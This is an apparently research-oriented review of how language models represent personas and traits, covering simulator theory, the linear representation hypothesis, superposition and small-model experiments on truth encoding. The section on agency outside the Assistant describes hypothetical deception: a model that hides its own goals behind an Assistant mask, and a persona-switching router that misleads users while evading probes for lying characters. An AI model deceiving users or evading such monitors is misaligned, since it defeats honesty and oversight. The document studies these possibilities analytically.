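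A model can learn about a character from descriptions as well as from examples of its behaviour. In an experiment cited by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training had included no demonstrations of this. Some of the Assistant's mistakes also suggest that it draws on human characters. For example, a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

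Marks and colleagues think the strict form is somewhat too strong. Some internal features appear only after post-training, though in one experiment by Minder and colleagues (2025) they made up less than 1% of the total. Many of these features concern behaviour specific to assistants, such as refusing requests.

Of the four accounts, the one by Marks and colleagues makes the most definite claim about internal variables. They argue that to simulate the Assistant, the network must maintain a model of the Assistant's psychology, including its traits, beliefs and goals, and that it builds this model largely from representations it already uses for other characters. But they warn that the evidence may exaggerate this reuse, because representations carried over from pretraining may be the easiest for researchers to interpret.

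### State is not compactness

A simulator needs some state for each character. If one version of the story in which Linda asks David for a reference has shown him to be loyal, and another has shown him to be scheming, a good predictor gives different probabilities to what he writes. Identical activity in the network would produce identical probabilities, so the activity must differ somewhere between the two versions. The network can work out David's character again from the text at every step rather than store it permanently, but whatever it works out must affect the prediction.

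This argument doesn't limit how many dimensions the difference occupies. In the extreme case described in *Simulators*, unlimited examples of every possible opening would let one recover the true rule just by counting what came next. Text generated from a table of those counts would portray honest and dishonest characters perfectly, even though no entry in the table would represent honesty.

No real network is big enough to hold such a table, so it has to compress. But a short rule can act on a state that takes many bits to describe. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, has a short rule: a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Describing an arbitrary pattern on a grid of a thousand cells still takes a thousand bits. A network might similarly apply short, general rules to a long description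 of David, with separate entries for his honesty about money, about colleagues and about his marriage.

The reuse that Marks and colleagues describe doesn't imply that the variables are compact either. If a network represented honesty across 500 dimensions, it could still use the same 500 for both David and the Assistant.

The accounts do give some support to compactness in the few-bits sense, since a few sentences can set up a recognisable chatbot character. But the other three senses need further premises. Traits must correlate in human writing, so that one number can predict many kinds of behaviour. Training must favour networks that compute such a number once and use it widely. And the network must store it along a direction, rather than in a more complicated form.

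*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper about what in a language model could count as an individual, separates claims of this sort from the simulator picture. One of its hypotheses is that persona vectors form a space, so that a combination of positions along them specifies a character's general dispositions. Another is that this space has stable regions that correspond to coherent personas. Both hypotheses could be true even if the space had hundreds of dimensions.

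### Prediction, imitation and simulation

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* argues that language models are predictors rather than simulators. Predicting a text can require different, and sometimes much harder, work than writing it. Suppose a web page gives the number 8,633, followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The writer may have picked the two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what follows, and imitating the writer's steps would not help.

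The same difference appears when a model predicts mistakes. To predict that a pupil will write "7 × 8 = 54", a model does best if it can both work out the right answer and estimate which errors this pupil tends to make, which requires more information than the pupil has. The objection therefore undermines the idea that a network thinks like the person whose words it predicts. It does not undermine the case for character variables, because the network must keep what the pupil believes separate from what is true.

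Defenders of the simulator view can reply that the simulation is in the text and that janus's claim doesn't require the model to contain a replica of anyone's mind. Similarly, a forecasting program trained only on past weather can generate a plausible week of weather without calculating how each parcel of air moves. This reply preserves the simulator view, but only as a claim about behaviour, which makes it even less informative about internal variables.

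The other complaint in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* is that the word "simulation" suggests one definite world running forward, whereas a model's output reflects every setting of the latent variables that could have produced the text so far, weighted by probability. Shanahan and colleagues already use "superposition" in this sense, and janus also writes of superpositions, so the disagreement is mostly about terminology. But it affects what researchers should look for. After an ambiguous opening, a model running a single simulation would represent either an honest author or a careless one, while a model making a prediction would represent the probability of each.

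*‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* argues that when a model continues its own output for a long time, errors build up and the text stops resembling what the model learned to predict. Future models may also detect that a text is model output and behave oddly as a result. The model's own mistakes would then become evidence for its character variable. An accidental false claim would make a careless author more likely, and the model might then continue the text as a careless author would. However, janus reported using GPT-3 to run simulations that kept their continuity for up to hundreds of pages.

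### Agency outside the Assistant

Even if the persona selection model is correct about the Assistant, it may not explain everything an AI assistant does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether any agency lies outside the Assistant. Agency here roughly means having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcome.

The shoggoth view, named after a monster in horror fiction, is at one extreme. On this view, the network has goals of its own, which may be nothing like a human's, and the Assistant is a mask that it could drop in a sufficiently unusual situation.

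In the opposite view, called the operating system view, the network runs characters as a computer runs programs, and only the characters have goals. In a relaxed version, post-training can make small additions, such as a filter that keeps sexual content out of every character's speech.

The router view lies in between. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged. The network might learn to estimate whether the user is getting bored and, if so, switch to another persona. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas had that goal. Such a switching mechanism would be simple, and its "goal" would be fairly predictable from the training. It could only switch between personas, so all of the output would still be in some persona's voice.

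Inspecting only a model's characters could miss deception caused by a router, a mechanism that switches between them. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, who truthfully says he doesn't know. Both deceive the user, but a probe for lying characters would probably miss the switch, since neither character lies in that case.

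Agency could also belong to an implied author. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that treats its conversations as a story like *Breaking Bad*, in which a helpful Assistant is later corrupted. The Assistant doesn't plan this corruption, so the danger would show up in an author variable rather than in the Assistant's character variables.

The main argument for locating agency in personas is that pretraining has already taught the network to model many people pursuing many goals, and adapting that machinery should be easier than building new machinery. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But they note that networks trained by reinforcement learning from random starting weights have become superhuman at chess and Go, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without personas. The argument is therefore weaker the more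 a model learns from scratch in post-training, and the evidence on how much models learn this way is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in pretraining text, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seemed to acquire chess-puzzle skills they had not had before.

Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short companion to the post, expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but much less that they explain it fully. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that human concepts such as "helpful" are fairly easy to select in a model, but argues that persona theory is and will remain an incomplete description of AI behaviour, which makes it a risky basis for a safety plan.

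### The coin-flip test

If the network had its own goals, they might show when it writes as someone other than the Assistant. Usually no such goals appear. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. Marks and colleagues take such behaviour as evidence against strong shoggoth views, but they also found exceptions.

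One test used a message in the user's voice that asked for one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads meant calculating the chance that two dice add up to seven, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks in earlier testing. Tails meant writing a program to work out how to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible, one of its least preferred. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued the user's turn. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, so heads made up about 99% of the continuations that gave either result.

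Marks and colleagues repeated the test on 50 prompts, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and assigning heads and tails both ways. Swapping the sides kept a general habit of writing "heads" from looking like a preference. Sonnet 4.5 still gave much higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

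The comparison with the base model is the strongest part of the test. Both models receive the same text, so the wording alone can't explain the bias. Post-training must have changed what the model predicts outside the Assistant's own turns, and we wouldn't expect a model that only predicts users' messages to bias the coin. In a related test, Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, with no dialogue, and changed the subject every time.

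These results don't establish that the network has goals separate from the Assistant's. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's. The model may instead have learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. A third possibility is that the Assistant's traits have leaked into other voices, which would be compatible with the operating system view.

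Two other papers make leakage more plausible. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that when models played assigned roles, their internal features kept a core associated with the Assistant, to varying degrees, and added role-specific features across the layers. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) asked models playing characters such as a pirate or a dragon which texts they would claim as their own. The best predictor of their answers compared how surprising a text was to the model as the character with how surprising it was to the model as the Assistant. This held even when another character had written the text. The Assistant therefore seems to remain a reference point while the model plays someone else. But in these experiments the model had been told to adopt a role, whereas in the coin-flip test it was continuing a user's message.

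The coin-flip test used only ten tasks and one post-trained model. If the dispreferred tasks were mostly harmful, as in the published example, a general aversion to harmful text could produce the same bias without any broader preference between tasks. Marks and colleagues measured only output probabilities, so the bias could come from a single direction in the model's activations or from thousands of small changes to the weights. A more informative experiment would record the network's activity during the user's turn, remove the features associated with the Assistant, and check whether the bias disappeared.

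## Mathematical reasons for traits to become linear directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that language models represent most concepts people can name, including a writer's honesty, as directions. A network could instead track honesty in a form that no single direction captures. The mathematical argument for the hypothesis starts from the model's last step, which converts its final list of numbers into probabilities for words. This argument is strong for contrasts between single words, such as "king" and "queen", but for character traits it depends on assumptions that hold only in part.

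### What the hypothesis claims

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three claims that researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. The subspace claim is that changing a concept always moves the representation in the same direction, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The measurement claim is that a linear probe can read the concept's probability. The intervention claim is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

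Their formal version builds on the subspace claim. A concept is anything that can change while everything else stays the same, and for simplicity it has two values. Pairs of words that differ only in the concept define it. The model has a vector for each word, and the concept has a linear representation if there is a single vector v such that, for every pair:

vector(word with value 1) − vector(word with value 0) = a positive number × v

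A matching definition applies to pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Park and colleagues prove that v works as a probe when the word version holds, and that the direction shared by the context pairs works for steering when the context version holds.

The converse is false, so a model can track a trait without satisfying the hypothesis. Suppose a network's state is two numbers, where honest letters give (0, 0), dishonest letters about money give (1, 0), and dishonest letters about love give (0, 1). A probe that adds the two numbers identifies every dishonest letter. But the step from honest to dishonest points in a different direction for each topic, so no single vector turns honest letters into dishonest ones for both topics. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same distinction for image models, where a linear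 probe can separate two classes even if there is no consistent direction between them.

The claim "honesty is linear" is therefore too vague to test. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), such a claim is well defined only for a given model, location in the network, definition of the feature and dataset. The survey also questions whether the hypothesis, as researchers usually state it, is falsifiable.

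### Log-odds between words are linear

At its last layer a language model has a state h, and each word w in the vocabulary has a vector u(w). (Strictly these are tokens, but whole words make the examples easier.) The model multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products to get the inner product h · u(w), and converts the results into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

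P(w | text so far) = exp(h · u(w)) / sum over all words v of exp(h · u(v))

The sum in the denominator is the same for every word, so it cancels when we compare two words a and b:

log [P(a) / P(b)] = h · (u(a) − u(b))

The log-odds between any two words are a linear function of the final state. This follows from the architecture, so it is also true of an untrained network.

Consider a letter in which the writer can say "child" or "brat", and later "unwise" or "stupid". Suppose the odds are as follows.

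| Choice | Odds for a courteous writer | Odds for a rude writer | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brat" against "child" | 1 to 16 | 1 to 2 | ln 8, about 2.1 |
| "stupid" against "unwise" | 1 to 2 | 4 to 1 | ln 8, about 2.1 |

Let r be the change in the final state when the model takes the writer to be rude instead of courteous. To predict both choices correctly, r must satisfy:

r · (u("brat") − u("child")) = r · (u("stupid") − u("unwise")) = 2.1

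One vector r can satisfy both equations, and thousands like them, if each rude word's vector differs from its polite counterpart's by the same amount along r. The network then needs only one adjustment for rudeness instead of a separate one for each pair of words.

The word vectors of a large vocabulary normally differ along every dimension of the space. When they do, the log-odds between words determine the state completely. If rudeness changes the log-odds between each pair of words by an amount that is the same in every context, though it may differ from pair to pair, then it must change the state by the same vector r in every context. In practice, the effect of rudeness depends on context, so a single direction can only approximate it. For example, a rude man filling in a tax form writes "child" like everyone else, so his rudeness would barely change the state there.

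Park and colleagues looked for shared directions in LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, using 27 concepts, mostly grammatical contrasts such as singular and plural, but also male and female, four pairs of languages and a few others. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between paired words lined up with the average difference for the concept's other pairs much better than differences between random words did. When they added the male-to-female direction to the model's state after openings such as "Long live the", the odds of "queen" over "king" rose and the odds of "King" over "king" did not change.

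None of the 27 concepts was a character trait, and such traits would be harder to define with word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that one pair can stand for several concepts. "Brat" is ruder than "child", but it also implies that the child behaves badly, so a direction built from this pair would mix the writer's rudeness with the child's bad behavior.

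### Angles that training does not fix

The training loss does not determine whether two trait directions are at right angles. Stretching the word vectors along one axis and shrinking the model's states along it by the same factor can change the angles between directions, but it leaves every inner product between a state and a word vector unchanged. The model's probabilities therefore stay the same, and so does the loss. Park and colleagues show that this holds for any invertible linear transformation of the word vectors, given a compensating change to the states.

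Such a transformation keeps parallel lines parallel and leaves the number of dimensions unchanged. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes an "all-or-none" theorem to the same effect. Under certain conditions, either every model with the same output probabilities has a given linear property or none does. But the transformation changes angles, lengths and shares of variance, such as the 70% that Lu and colleagues reported for their role space. A claim that honesty and kindness are unrelated because their directions are at right angles therefore depends on how angles are measured. Park and colleagues choose a measure that puts concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, at right angles.

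Even then, right angles may be weak evidence. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and found orderly geometric relations among more than 900 of them. An online critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the same relations appear almost everywhere, including where they should not appear under the theory.

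### How training could align the differences

The softmax formula allows word pairs to share a direction but doesn't explain why training would make them do so. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers two explanations, both within a simplified model of language.

In this model, a fixed number of concepts each take the value 0 or 1, and every combination of values corresponds to exactly one word. A context determines the values of some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. The probability of a word is the probability of its combination of values, given the values the context determines. The concepts may depend on one another, and a graph shows which ones are directly dependent. The network learns one vector for each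 context and one for each word, and combines them with the softmax.

The first explanation, Theorem 3 in the paper, concerns contexts that leave a concept open. Jiang and colleagues assume that in all such contexts, and for every pair of words that differ only in the concept, the model's log-odds match the concept's overall log-odds:

log [P(word with value 0 | context) / P(word with value 1 | context)] = log [P(value 0) / P(value 1)]

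By the softmax formula, the left side is the inner product of the context's vector with the difference between the two word vectors. The right side is the same number for every pair, so "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" have equal inner products with every context vector of this kind. The two differences are therefore equal, and so parallel, within the space that those context vectors span. The theorem does not constrain any part of them outside that space.

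The assumption holds when the concepts are statistically independent, because learning that a person is royal then doesn't help predict the person's gender. Jiang and colleagues also prove a version for dependent concepts. If a concept depends directly on k others, the differences may need up to 2^k dimensions, one for each combination of the others' values. For a concept that depends on ten others, the limit is 1,024 dimensions.

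Theorem 4 doesn't need independence. It concerns contexts that settle the concept, where one word of each pair has a probability of zero. The softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the log-odds further apart. Let d be the difference between the word vectors in one pair, h1 the vector of a context in which the concept is 1, and h0 the vector of a context in which it is 0. The simplified loss is:

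sum over word pairs of [exp(−d · h1) + exp(d · h0)]

Suppose training changes the word vectors and leaves h1 and h0 fixed. For every pair, training then pushes d · h1 as high as possible and d · h0 as low as possible. Each step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adds some of h1 to d and subtracts some of h0. Over many steps, these changes become much larger than the random starting values. Jiang and colleagues prove that every d ends up pointing the same way, because the best direction for separating h1 from h0 is the same for all pairs.

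Another theorem covers the case where training also changes the context vectors. If all the vectors start at right angles to one another, with word vectors equal in length and context vectors equal in length, then the difference between the context vectors also lines up with the differences between the word vectors. But both theorems consider a single concept, with contexts that give information about nothing else. In real training, thousands of other concepts affect the same vectors.

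Jiang and colleagues tested the combined effect by simulation. They generated random networks of three to seven dependent concepts and trained models with as many dimensions as there were concepts. They measured how well the differences for the same concept lined up, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. The averages were 0.97 to 1.00 for words and 0.97 to 0.99 for contexts, so dependence between concepts did much less harm than the 2^k limit would allow. However, they drew every conditional probability from the range 0.3 to 0.7, so no concept strongly predicted another. When they made some combinations of concepts impossible, the word differences still lined up reasonably well, but the context differences lined up less well.

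Jiang and colleagues also tested the theory on LLaMA-2, using matching book passages in pairs of languages. For each pair, they averaged the difference between the model's states on the two versions and compared it with the 27 word-based directions of Park and colleagues. The French-to-Spanish difference aligned best with related word concepts, as the theory predicts. The match was looser than in the simulations, and they suggest that abstract concepts may not always lie in one dimension. Language is also a very favourable test case, since a single word often shows whether a text is in French or Spanish.

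### Honesty and malice under these assumptions

Honesty shows in whole statements rather than single words, because liars use the same vocabulary as everyone else. Results in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) suggest that the log-odds argument may extend to whole statements. The researchers built tables with a row for each opening and columns for possible continuations, and filled them with the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. In a range of models, each row was close to a weighted mixture of a limited number of patterns. The softmax formula alone does not guarantee this, because it constrains only the next token.

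If the log-probability of a continuation is roughly an inner product between one vector for the opening and another for the continuation, the same subtraction would make the log-odds between a truthful sentence and a false one roughly linear in the opening's vector. A trait that shifts many such log-odds equally could then correspond to one direction. But Golowich and colleagues did not find a small number of patterns that reproduced the tables exactly. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the error shrank gradually as they increased the number of patterns from 5 to 500. Their vectors also summarise a model's outputs, and need not match anything in its residual stream.

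Theorem 4 doesn't apply well to malice because it relies on words that never occur, and malicious writers make some sentences more common but hardly any impossible. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) studied which words can follow a context separately from how often each one does. In their analysis, the vectors of two contexts that allow the same set of next words come to point in the same direction, even if the words' frequencies differ. A separate component of each vector encodes the frequencies, and it stays limited in size while the other component keeps growing. If courteous and rude writers can both continue "Your plan is" with "unwise" or "stupid", the difference between them would lie entirely in the smaller component.

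The model would still represent the trait, since predicting the frequencies requires it, but its signal would be faint compared with grammar and topic, and Theorem 4 would give no reason for it to be a single direction. The analysis assumes that the model has at least as many dimensions as words in its vocabulary and is trained until the loss can fall no further. Zhao and colleagues confirmed the analysis on small transformers, one of which had a vocabulary of only 104 words. LLaMA-2 has about 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, so the effect may be weaker in real models.

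Traits are also correlated, so honesty would have many neighbours in the graph, and the independent version of Theorem 3 would not apply. Mild dependence appeared harmless in the simulations, but they did not include strong dependence. Correlation also makes probes less reliable. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could pick up maleness. A probe for dishonesty could pick up hostility in the same way.

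The theorems also assume that a concept is either 0 or 1, but a model often assigns a writer's trait a probability in between. Suppose the model gives equal probability to the writer of the letter being courteous or rude, and that both kinds of writer mention the child equally often. Averaging the two probabilities of "brat" gives 20%, which puts its log-odds about 65% of the way from the courteous value to the rude one. The same calculation puts the log-odds of "stupid" only 46% of the way. No point on the straight line between the courteous and rude states gives both results, so an ideal predictor's final state would follow a curve as evidence of rudeness builds up. A single direction would capture only the curve's overall trend.

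The most serious gap is that the derivation covers only the final state. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers, yet a character trait usually can't be a fixed direction in the final state. In the persona tests of Bigelow and colleagues, the answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half. Adding a fixed vector to the final state would raise the log-odds of "Yes" by the same amount every time, so the answers would fit the persona better on one half and worse on the other. Steering nevertheless made the answers fit better overall, and it typically worked in only one or a few layers. Later layers must have combined the added vector with the content of each question.

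For intermediate layers, the remaining argument is that directions are convenient. Each later part of a transformer starts by taking weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream. It can therefore read a trait stored along a direction with one set of weights, while a trait stored in a more tangled form would need extra computation wherever the network used it. This makes a direction likely for a trait with many uses, but doesn't prove that one exists. It also gives no reason to expect a direction for a trait that affects only one kind of sentence.

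### Superposition

A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn to do this when most features are absent most of the time. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one is active at strength 1, the other two read −0.5, and the network can correct this by setting negative values to zero. When two are active together, interference reduces each reading to 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for rare features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), common and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare or unimportant ones share space. In networks that are too narrow, some features may get no direction at all, according to *Emergent phases of superposition*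 (2026). A trait such as formality, which is relevant to almost every document, should have a cleaner direction than a rare one such as sadism.

Superposition affects two of the senses of "compact". It removes one reason to expect few shared dimensions, since a network short of space can give forty traits forty overlapping directions instead of reducing them to three underlying numbers. It also means that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the best direction for steering with it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with features for "cat" and "happy" whose directions overlap. If "happy" adds (1, 0) to the state and "cat" adds (0.6, 0.8), a probe that reads only the second number detects cats without interference from happiness, but making the text about cats means adding (0.6, 0.8). This may partly explain why Sadeghi and Becker's best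 probes were not their best steering vectors.

### Features that need more than one dimension

Some features do not fit on a line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. A circle puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a line would put them at opposite ends, and adding two days becomes a rotation. Engels and colleagues altered the circles inside Mistral 7B and another model, Llama 3 8B, and found evidence that these models use them to calculate with days and months.

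Many features that seem to need two dimensions are pairs of simpler ones. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift of the axes can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they are roughly independent, and dog breeds are reducible because a dog has only one breed. The circle of weekdays comes much closer to being irreducible than typical clusters of features do.

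These circles contradict the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not the broader idea of linear structure. Engels and colleagues stress that a circle still lies in a small flat subspace, and they propose that a model's state is a sum of many such low-dimensional features.

Malice might split into swindling, stalking and arson, which seldom occur in the same text. By this definition, it would then be several one-dimensional features rather than one multidimensional feature. Carelessness with the truth is a better candidate for an irreducible feature. When it comes in degrees, a writer's estimated error rate and the certainty of that estimate are separate numbers, but they depend on each other. The estimate stays near the average after only a few claims and reaches extreme values only with plenty of evidence. Engels and colleagues cite a case of this general kind, in which a small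 transformer trained on an artificial source spread its probabilities over several dimensions in a fractal pattern.

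## Experiments with small models trained on artificial authors

Researchers can't look up how honest the writers of real web pages were, or how many separate traits they had, so they invent authors. They write a program that generates text from authors of known types, then train a small network on the text alone. A probe can usually read an author's type from the network's activity. The number of dimensions the type takes up depends largely on how the experimenter set up the authors.

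### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Three types of author each write a third of the articles in Andreas's toy encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions drawn at random from one author's beliefs and does not name the author.

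Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 of these articles. An LSTM carries a hidden state, in this case a list of 512 numbers, from each token to the next. Of the new articles it generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and the other 36% only an O-type author. The network had learned to keep each article consistent with one author, although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new articles.

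That may be as good as any reader could do. If the A and B sets are equal in size and don't overlap, and each proposition is one token, an O-type author has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five propositions all from the same set, and so looking like an A-type or B-type author. A third of the authors are O-type, so the best possible guesser would be right 97.9% of the time.

Andreas also started the network from the average hidden state over A-type articles. The network then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise, so the hidden state controls which author the network imitates. A single B proposition makes an article O-type, so if the 89% refers to whole articles, an error in about 1% of propositions would explain the other 11%. But Andreas replaced all 512 numbers in the hidden state at once, so the experiment doesn't show that a single direction controls which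 author the network imitates.

A similar thing can happen when real authors disagree about something simple. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, and it predicted whether ratings were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. But favourability is about the easiest author variable to learn, because almost every sentence of a review bears on it.

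### Truthful agents with and without a common pattern

Honesty is more abstract than membership of a committee faction, because two honest people may write about different subjects. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) studied when a network would group such people together. They invented arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning (addition) and 1 under its false meaning (subtraction). Each training equation began with a token naming the agent who wrote it. Truthful agents used an operator's true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20% of the time.

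Joshi and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on equations from four agents. In one version of the data, two agents were truthful on every operator and the other two were untruthful on every operator. In the second version, each agent was truthful on a different set of operators, so no agent was truthful in general. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict, from the network's activity at the equals sign, whether the network was about to give the true answer. They trained the probe on half of the operators and tested it on the rest. With 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators, the probe scored higher on networks trained on the first version of the data, and its scores varied less from run to run.

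The probe result doesn't establish that the network has a shared variable for truthfulness, because the probe could have learned to recognise two names instead. In the clustered data, an agent's name alone determines whether it is truthful, and the probe's training data included all four names.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by testing the network on an operator for which it has never seen a given agent's answers. The network saw three of seven agents use all four operators, and the other four agents use only three. When the fully observed agents included two truthful agents and an untruthful one, the network gave mostly true answers on the fourth operator for a partly observed agent who had been truthful on the other three, and mostly false answers for one who had been untruthful on them. When the fully observed agents were each truthful on a different pair of operators,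 the network gave false answers for the most truthful partly observed agent. The fully observed agent most similar to that one was untruthful on the fourth operator, and the network apparently copied that behavior.

The training data in both versions included true answers for every operator, but treating "truthful" as a single property of an agent was useful only in the clustered version. Whether a network forms a general honesty variable therefore depends on how traits are distributed among authors, as well as on the training task.

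Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the network identifies the speaker and then computes only that agent's answer, or computes both the true and false answers and picks one. They trained separate probes for the two answers on the network's activity just before it replied. For the most untruthful agent, the probes recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false answer 96% of the time. For the most truthful agent, the figures were 100% and 79%. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation scored about 45% to 48% for true answers and 25% for false ones. So the network had computed both answers, whichever agent was speaking.

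If large models work this way, making one more honest requires changing only which answer it selects, and that change should take few bits. This might help explain another result from Joshi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a chat model on truthful answers to some questions raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. But their artificial task made true and false answers equally hard to compute, while real falsehoods may be easier or harder to compute than the truth. Every equation also began with the agent's name, so the network didn't have to infer the author from the text.

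### A single bit for truth

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed the agents' names and modeled the author as one hidden bit. They start from the conjecture that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

To check this against real text, they used a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled every mention of an event. Of the roughly 71,000 mentions with a definite label, 2.1% were false. If false mentions were scattered at random, about 0.044% of pairs of mentions from the same article would both be false. The actual rate was 0.09%, about twice as high.

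This clustering is real, but it is weak evidence for a trait of the writer. The labels describe events rather than authors, and a careful report that a planned strike did not happen also mentions an event that isn't real. The effect is also small. If one mention in an article is false, the chance that another is false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%. On average, knowing the status of one mention would save only about 0.0003 bits in predicting the status of another.

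The artificial text makes the connection perfect. Each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability ρ (the Greek letter rho), both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator draws both at random from M possible attributes. Suppose the network has memorised the facts and M is very large. Its loss on the final token is then:

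| Example | Loss if the network knows whether the example is true | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | −log ρ |
| False | log M | log M − log(1 − ρ) |

Weighting the rows by how often they occur gives the average saving from tracking the hidden bit:

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is the entropy of the bit, which is 1 bit when half of the examples are true, about 0.08 bits when 99% are true, and about 0.01 bits when 99.9% are. The network can gain nearly all of it because a random attribute is hardly ever correct by chance, so the network can predict from the first attribute whether the last one will be reliable.

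Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 512 such facts, with 99% of examples true. The networks memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but they still gave the memorised attribute a probability near 1 after a false statement, which produced a high loss. A linear probe could not separate true examples from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples. The separation then appeared abruptly, and at roughly the same time the networks began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability after false statements.

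Some of this delay is unavoidable, since a network can't recognise "France Rome" as false before it knows the capital of France. But the networks had known the facts for thousands of batches before they used them to recognise falsehoods. The delay was longer when falsehoods were rarer. The separation still appeared when 99.9% of examples were true, but never when all of them were.

### How normalisation produces a truth direction

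The earlier theorems about pairs of words do not explain why a model should represent truth as a direction, because no single word marks a statement as false. Ravfogel and colleagues found a different explanation by analysing a simplified one-layer network. It depends on normalisation, a standard transformer step that rescales the list of numbers to a fixed length.

In the simplified network, the token "France" adds a component for Paris to the stream and subtracts one for France. The token "Paris" adds the France component and subtracts the Paris one, so the contributions cancel after the true statement "France Paris". After "France Rome", the stream is left with Paris and Italy added, and France and Rome subtracted. False statements therefore leave a longer vector than true ones, but its direction is different for each false pair.

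A linear probe cannot separate true pairs from false ones when each token contributes to the vector separately. For example, France–Paris and Italy–Rome are true pairs, while France–Rome and Italy–Paris are false. Both groups contain the same tokens, so their vectors have the same sum. Any linear score therefore has the same total for both groups, and cannot put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

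Normalisation divides the vector by its length. Any component that is the same in every example, such as the marker for a token's position, is then larger after a true statement than after a false one. If every contribution has strength 1, this component is 0.71 after a true statement and 0.58 after a false one, so a threshold between those values separates all true examples from false ones. The rescaling also makes the network's next prediction more confident after a true statement, which lowers the loss.

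In the trained networks, as in the proof, a probe did no better than chance before normalisation and succeeded after it. Ravfogel and colleagues then trained ordinary small transformers, with two to nine layers, on English sentences about facts such as where someone works. They paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. The networks again memorised first and separated true from false later. But they trained each network on only one kind of fact, so the experiment doesn't show that a single direction separates true from false for every kind.

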